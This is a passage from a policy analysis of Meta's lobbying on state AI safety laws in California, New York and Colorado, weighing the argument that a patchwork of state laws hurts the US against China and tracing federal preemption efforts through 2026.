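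### The RAISE Act

About two weeks before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (3 December 2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had "concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act". The report is good evidence that Meta cared about the legislation, but it doesn't show what the company asked for.

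Hochul obtained changes that included dropping the ban on risky releases, and she was also bringing New York's rules close to California's. Many companies besides Meta stood to gain from that, so the timing alone doesn't show that Meta was responsible for the changes.

The AI Alliance campaigned publicly against the act and ran advertisements against it in late 2025. The year before, Transformer's *Wiener*, an article about SB 1047, had described the group as backed by Meta and IBM. Meta helped found the AI Alliance, so the campaign is relevant to Meta's record, but the group has many other members and speaks on its own behalf. Andreessen Horowitz's groups and Leading the Future ran separate campaigns.

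### Colorado

Meta's position in Colorado is the least clear. Lobbyist filings there can show whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill. Any filings for Meta on the original AI act, the 2025 bill that postponed it (SB 25B-004) or the 2026 replacement would be better evidence of its views than the positions of the business groups it belongs to.

About 150 lobbyists took part in the August 2025 special session, when legislators postponed the original act. That total includes lobbyists for all clients, so it reflects how much was at stake for business in general and is not evidence about Meta. Meta may have had less reason to fight here than in California, since the 2026 law leaves out much of its core business.

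### Liability, release and disclosure

Meta openly opposed the bill that would have restricted releases and made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. It praised SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. This suggests that Meta objects much more to liability and limits on releases than to disclosure.

Two bills are a small sample, though, and the politics changed between them. SB 53 followed recommendations from experts Newsom convened after the veto. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* observed that Silicon Valley no longer seemed at war with Wiener. A company also gives up little by praising a law the governor has already signed.

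The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have been a better test of what Meta objects to most, because it banned risky releases but did not provide for damages. If Meta asked Hochul to remove the ban and leave the reporting duties unchanged, that would be strong evidence that it objected mainly to restrictions on release.

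## Do differing state laws weaken the United States against China?

There is little sign so far that differing state laws have weakened the United States against China. Only a small share of the 1,100 state bills that Meta cited would regulate AI companies in general, and California and New York now have nearly the same rules for frontier developers. American companies have kept releasing frontier models since SB 53 took effect. The concern is more plausible for stricter laws that states might pass later.

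The AI industry argues that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an edge, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. States are passing many AI laws that differ from one another.
2. Complying with all of them is expensive.
3. The expense slows American developers.
4. China gains as a result.
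5. States should therefore hold back, or Congress should preempt their laws.

Someone who doubts that China gains can still want Congress to act, because one rule is usually simpler to follow than several.

### The case for one national rule

In 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Meta responded that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Uber and JPMorgan Chase explicitly asked for federal preemption. JPMorgan runs more than 500 AI and machine learning systems, so the complaint extends beyond companies that build frontier models.

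Meta's comments also mentioned China, but in arguing against export controls on open-source models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta as calling these models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta warned that the controls would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for the world. Export controls are federal policy, so the warning has no direct bearing on state laws.

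Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued more broadly in a Meta-sponsored interview, Axios' *Inside the AI race*, that policymakers had to let American companies make the investments needed to compete with China, which he said would invest a trillion dollars in AI by 2030. His examples of obstacles that the Action Plan would remove were energy, power transmission and access to data.

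Meta's worries about state laws and China are most closely connected for open-weight models. If liability like SB 1047's led Meta to keep its weights private, programmers around the world might build on Chinese models instead. That fear is reasonable because the best open-weight models already come from China. But neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act imposes that kind of liability, so this is an argument against SB 1047 and any future law like it.

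Like Meta, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, expected SB 1047 to discourage open-source releases. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, she wrote that the bill could therefore have a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI" and that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

The letter matters because Lofgren supports AI regulation in principle and represents a party more willing to regulate. But she does not mention China in it or object to differences among state laws, and most of her objections would apply equally to a federal version of SB 1047. She did call for federal action after the veto, in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

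Other defenders of preemption connect the patchwork directly to China. Bloomberg Government's commentary *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warned that restrictive and fragmented state laws could cause the industry to lose its lead to China. The policy analyst Adam Thierer worries instead that California and New York will end up setting AI policy for the whole country. Residents of other states cannot vote out the legislators who write those laws, and this objection does not depend on competition with China.

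### The case for state laws

Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act, agree that a federal law would be better, but they acted because Congress had not passed one. Gounardes said Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". "The optimal version is one that exists," Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

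Bores also argued that competition gives companies a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. If two developers are about to release rival models and one spends an extra month testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon, it may lose customers or its next round of funding to the other. A law requiring both to test would remove that disadvantage. Bores called such a requirement "a basic floor of safety", and said companies had shown the need for it by failing to keep voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

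Bores was defending the stricter June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. The laws now on the books provide a lower floor.

The China argument is the same reasoning applied internationally. A minimum standard that binds American companies but not their Chinese rivals could put the American companies at a disadvantage for being more careful. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much the American rules burden companies and what rules Chinese developers face.

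Some supporters of state laws would want to keep them even if Congress acted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On this view, preemption would stop states from responding to harms that Congress had not foreseen.

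### How many state laws there are

Meta's figure of 1,100 bills is about right, but most of them never became law. Winters and Weiland (2025) examined a Vanderbilt University database in *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group critical of preemption. The database held 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them by August, and some of those only set up task forces or allocated money.

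For a narrower count, Winters and Weiland used a tracker kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It lists only bills that apply to private organisations and are not limited to one sector. In July 2025 it contained 56 bills, about a twentieth as many as the Vanderbilt database, and 6 of them had passed.

The narrow count leaves out some burdens, such as the health care laws that a company selling AI to hospitals must obey. It also predates the signing of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Federal pressure has not slowed state lawmaking since then, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and states have added rules on chatbots, AI therapy and other uses. A 2026 count on the same basis would be higher than 6, though almost certainly far below 1,100.

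Two of Winters and Weiland's other figures are less helpful. They point out that AI bills made up only about 0.4 per cent of all state legislation. But one strict law can cost a company more than a hundred laws that set up task forces would. They also found that 62 per cent of the AI bills signed in 2025 came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, which shows that Republican states legislate on AI too. This does not answer Thierer's argument, because the frontier-model laws that Roll Call identifies come from California, New York and Illinois.

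### How much the laws differ

New York's law now follows California's closely. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) compared SB 53 with the then-pending RAISE amendment and found that the provisions New York had borrowed matched California's text by about 95 per cent. That figure overstates how alike the two laws are as a whole because it covers only the borrowed provisions, but the newspaper judged the laws nearly indistinguishable in regulatory effect.

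The remaining differences rarely put the laws in conflict. Suppose a large developer discovers a critical safety incident on a Monday. New York will require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Since both states define such an incident in the same way, the company can comply with both laws by sending the same facts to each state by Thursday, though New York's shorter deadline makes the work more urgent.

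The San Francisco Public Press argued that technology lobbyists failed to win a national standard in Washington but got "something almost as good" in matching state laws. Those laws may diverge, because New York's new office can write its own rules, and Gounardes told the newspaper that legislators might try again to require reports before anyone is hurt. Each additional state that passes a frontier AI law could also introduce different rules.

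Colorado's law adds a separate duty because it deals with decisions about individuals rather than catastrophic risks. A company can be subject to both that law and SB 53 without the two conflicting.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's. California has its own regulations on automated decisions, and Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that result in illegal discrimination. An employer hiring in all three states has to follow three sets of rules for the same software.

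State laws can differ more sharply on contracts. Goodwin notes that Colorado voids clauses that shift responsibility for discrimination claims between a tool's developer and the business using it. A vendor whose standard national contract includes such a clause will need different terms for Colorado. These burdens fall mostly on employers, lenders, hospitals and their software suppliers, while the race with China that Meta describes is mainly between frontier developers.

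### What compliance costs

Claims that differing state laws do harm are much easier to find than measurements of that harm. NetChoice (2025), one of Meta's trade groups, told the White House that a 50-state patchwork creates "impossible compliance burdens". "Impossible" is an exaggeration for frontier models, because the California and New York laws are so similar.

The Bloomberg Government commentary describes AI governance as a $227 million industry. That figure is the size of the market, not an estimate of what state laws cost. Companies also buy governance services to follow European law and to manage their own risks. Even if the whole sum were due to state laws, it would be modest for an industry as large as AI.

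A useful estimate would compare the cost of following several state laws with that of following one national law. The difference is probably small for large frontier developers at present. A company that has written a safety framework and model reports for California can reuse most of that work in New York. New York's extra filings and fees are likely to be small next to the revenue of any company large enough to owe them.

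Startups have less money for lawyers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare them most of the compliance work. A startup that sells hiring or lending software faces more of that work in Colorado, because the state's law has no comparable revenue threshold for developers.

### Delayed models, investment and China

A documented case of a state law delaying a model or driving investment abroad would greatly strengthen the China argument. The one example in Lofgren's letter comes from Europe, where Meta decided in July 2024 not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Lofgren attributed the decision to Europe's precautionary rules.

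The episode shows that a company may withhold a product from a place whose rules it dislikes. But Meta made that choice in response to the rules of a whole continent, and the immediate effect was on European users. The episode does not show that American development slowed or that a Chinese company benefited.

SB 53 is a more direct test, because developers have had to follow it since January 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 that November, and it is now among the strongest public models, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three companies are based in California. No one can observe how fast they would have progressed without SB 53, but their output makes a large slowdown unlikely. Their output is weaker evidence about the effects of a stricter law, since SB 53 does not let the state block a release.

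The race also depends on chips and electricity. In its comments on the Action Plan, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and projected that American AI developers would need 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027, according to PYMNTS. Meeting that need for power probably matters far more to the race than the paperwork SB 53 requires.

China also regulates AI. The stricter its rules become, the less American safety rules will disadvantage American companies. But China's rules are national, and critics of differing state laws want national rules for the United States too.

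### Preemption in Congress

The most ambitious attempt at preemption was the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House passed in 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. Chip Pickering, head of the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for it on behalf of members including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Pickering called the policy important "in the race against China", according to AppleInsider. The four companies declined to comment. The report is good evidence that Meta's trade association wanted the moratorium, but weaker evidence of what Meta itself asked for.

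Senators tried to make the proposal easier to accept. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* summarised a version that attached conditions to $500 million in federal AI funding, which states could refuse. A later compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but the deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Perrigo and Chow, 2025). Despite concern about China, even most Republicans were not persuaded to suspend state laws without a federal replacement.

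The White House then turned to federal funding. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, said federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws", according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025). In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Meta, OpenAI and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. Meta launched its super PAC a month later, so it was trying to influence state and federal policy at the same time.

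In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws by itself. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center maintains that no president or agency can, and has contested every federal attempt at preemption since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House later published a national AI policy framework that again called for preemption. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that it lacked "clear, enforceable federal guardrails", as Common Dreams reported.

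In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which came closer to answering that objection. It would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. In return, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, much as they do under SB 53. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per day, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards.

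The draft would replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call described. It would also displace California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking. Laws on the use of AI would survive, probably including most of Colorado's. The draft would therefore make the frontier rules uniform, though they are already similar, and keep the state rules on automated decisions, which vary more.

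Safety groups still opposed the draft. Carson said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The November 2026 elections changed who would have to agree to any such bargain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and will take control in January 2027. The result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws, according to Rijo (2026, *Democrats win Congress*). The incoming majority wants to regulate AI, but McQue (2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*) expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

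In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) noted that any new law would have to survive a presidential veto, and saw this as an opening for light-touch rules. A moratorium with no federal safeguards now has little chance of passing, and strict federal rules that leave every state law in place would probably be vetoed. That leaves some room for a trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) likewise expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought a federal standard was possible.
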